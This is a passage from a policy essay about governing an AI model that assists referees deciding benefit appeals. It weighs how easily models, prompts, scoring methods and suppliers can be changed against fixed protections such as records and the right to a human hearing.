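The queue grows by 22 appeals a day in the first week and then shrinks by two a day once the reserve arrives. That leaves very little room for illness or holidays. The reserve referees also leave about $138,000 worth of other work undone over those 11 weeks. But without a reserve, 1,320 people would be waiting at the end of the quarter, and the queue would still be growing.

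Withdrawing the model from one group is much easier than withdrawing it entirely. If the fault affects only claimants with poor English, the chief referee could have people decide all 200 of their monthly appeals without the model and keep using it for the other 800. The agency could do this on the first day without recalling anyone, though it would lose its random comparison for everyone else. This option makes it easier to act on early evidence, because a false alarm would cause little disruption.

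The plan doesn't cover reopening old cases. Suppose the agency has refused 3,000 appeals with the model's help in the past six months. If its records show that only 200 of those files contained late medical letters, reopening those 200 would take 50 referee days and cost about $21,000. Without those records, it might have to reopen all 3,000, at a cost of over $300,000. Either way, it would need temporary staff, because its own referees would be fully occupied with new appeals.

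### When easy change is a danger

The agency could also use its freedom to treat claimants worse, though the argument so far has assumed it will treat them better. An agency that can replace its model in a day may also be able to replace a cautious prompt with a harsher one, or drop a supplier that objects to how it uses the model. For example, when the Pentagon removed Claude, it also removed Anthropic's limits on how the model could be used.

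Recent US policies show several ways a safeguard can disappear without being repealed, the simplest being a waiver. According to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), a new provision lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including a ban on a particular use. Because one official can lift it, such a ban is closer to a default setting than a fixed rule.

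An institution can also put a system in a category with weaker rules. Federal agencies have to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on people. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks some uses that support evaluating job applicants probably fall outside this category. The benefits agency could similarly argue that its model only supports the referee who signs the ruling. If referees sign nearly every draft, that argument would be misleading even if technically true.

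*Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that, according to the National Archives, the usual rules on keeping records don't have to be followed when AI is used for "personal convenience". This may be sensible for a worker who uses AI to tidy up an email. But if a referee privately asks a chatbot whether a claimant sounds honest, the answer could influence the ruling without appearing in the file.

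Frequent change can also weaken accountability even when everyone means well. Suppose the agency adjusts its prompt every week, and each version handles about 50 appeals from claimants with poor English. If the error rate for these claimants rises from 10% to 15%, each version will make seven or eight errors instead of five, which could easily be chance. If one version ran for six months, it would make 180 errors instead of 120, which would be hard to miss. With weekly versions, the agency can also answer every complaint by saying that it has already replaced the version responsible.

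The agency could reduce this problem by making ordinary changes once a quarter and allowing only urgent repairs in between, though it would then fix small faults more slowly. It should also add up results across versions and hold the same official responsible for every version.

### What should be replaceable

These dangers don't justify freezing the whole system. The agency should be able to change the parts that do the work more easily than the protections for people who might suffer from it. One possible division is this:

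| Part | Who can change it | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, prompt or supplier | The agency | The new version passes the agency's tests for every group |
| Scoring method | The agency, with an outside auditor's agreement | The old and new methods run side by side for six months |
| Records | The agency can keep more; only the legislature can let it keep less | Nobody deletes a record while the claimant can still challenge the ruling |
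| Limits on use | The agency or supplier can add limits; only the legislature can lower the legal minimum | The supplier states its limits before the agency signs |
| Right to appeal to a person | The legislature | Claimants' representatives can object before the vote |

Scoring methods are the hardest part to classify as fixed or revisable. They have to be replaceable, because the old method may turn out to have missed something important, such as whether claimants felt able to explain themselves. But an agency that can change its scoring method on its own can make a bad model look good. Running the old and new methods side by side for a time lets outsiders see whether a better score comes from a better model or just from the change in method.

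The protections should also stay in force whichever supplier the agency uses. If the right to a hearing exists only in a prompt or a supplier's terms, it can disappear the next time the agency migrates to another system. Even government guidance may be too easy to change. According to National Law Review, a companion memorandum to M-25-22 requires federal agencies to offer appeals or other remedies to people affected by AI-enabled decisions, and to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But the budget office can replace its memoranda without a vote in Congress, as it did when M-25-22 replaced guidance from 2024. GSA can also rescind its new clause, at least until it completes a formal rulemaking.

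Fixed protections can also preserve a mistake. Suppose a law guarantees every claimant an in-person hearing at a county office. That may have been the fairest method available when the law passed, but a disabled claimant might later prefer a video call. The law could instead guarantee that claimants can explain their case to someone who can change the result. That wording leaves room for better methods, but an agency might try to satisfy it with a two-minute phone call. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the in-person hearing as the default, let each claimant choose another form, and have an independent tribunal approve the forms on offer.

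People can disagree about whether a change strengthens or weakens a protection. A compulsory hearing, for example, protects claimants who need to explain themselves but delays payment to those whose files already prove their case. If the rules let anyone strengthen a protection and make only weakening difficult, the agency should have to use the slower procedure for any change that helps some claimants and harms others.

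### Who should hold the power

The agency has a good claim to control its own tools. It knows the work, can act within a day, and answers to elected officials if something goes wrong. It shouldn't need a legislative vote to correct a prompt that causes date errors. But the agency also saves money when it drops a safeguard, and most of the people who lose from this don't know about it. These are good reasons to give it control of models and suppliers but not of appeal rights.

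A supplier may know more than the agency about how its model fails, because it sees problems across many customers. It should be able to refuse to sell the model for a use it considers unsafe, and that refusal can benefit an agency whose officials are overconfident. But claimants can't vote a supplier out, and a supplier may abandon its limits to keep a large customer. It also may not know what the agency does with the model. A supplier's limits are therefore a poor substitute for law, though they are useful as extra protection.

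The legislature has the strongest claim to set the minimum, because it decides in public and its rules apply to every supplier. But it is slow, often lacks technical knowledge, and can be hostile to people who claim benefits. Courts can protect some rights against a hostile majority, but usually only after someone has been harmed and brought a case. The legislature should therefore define protections by what claimants are owed, and leave the choice of software to the agency.

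Emergencies test this division. After a flood, the agency might receive 5,000 appeals in a month and be unable to hold a hearing for each. Without a waiver, people could wait months for money they need immediately, but if the agency can waive whatever it likes, it could use the flood as an excuse to let the model refuse people without a hearing. The legislature could allow a waiver for 30 days, require the agency to publish its reasons, and let an outside tribunal end it early. The waiver could also let the agency pay claimants without a hearing but not refuse them without one. Some people would then receive money they weren't entitled to, and the agency would probably recover only part of it.
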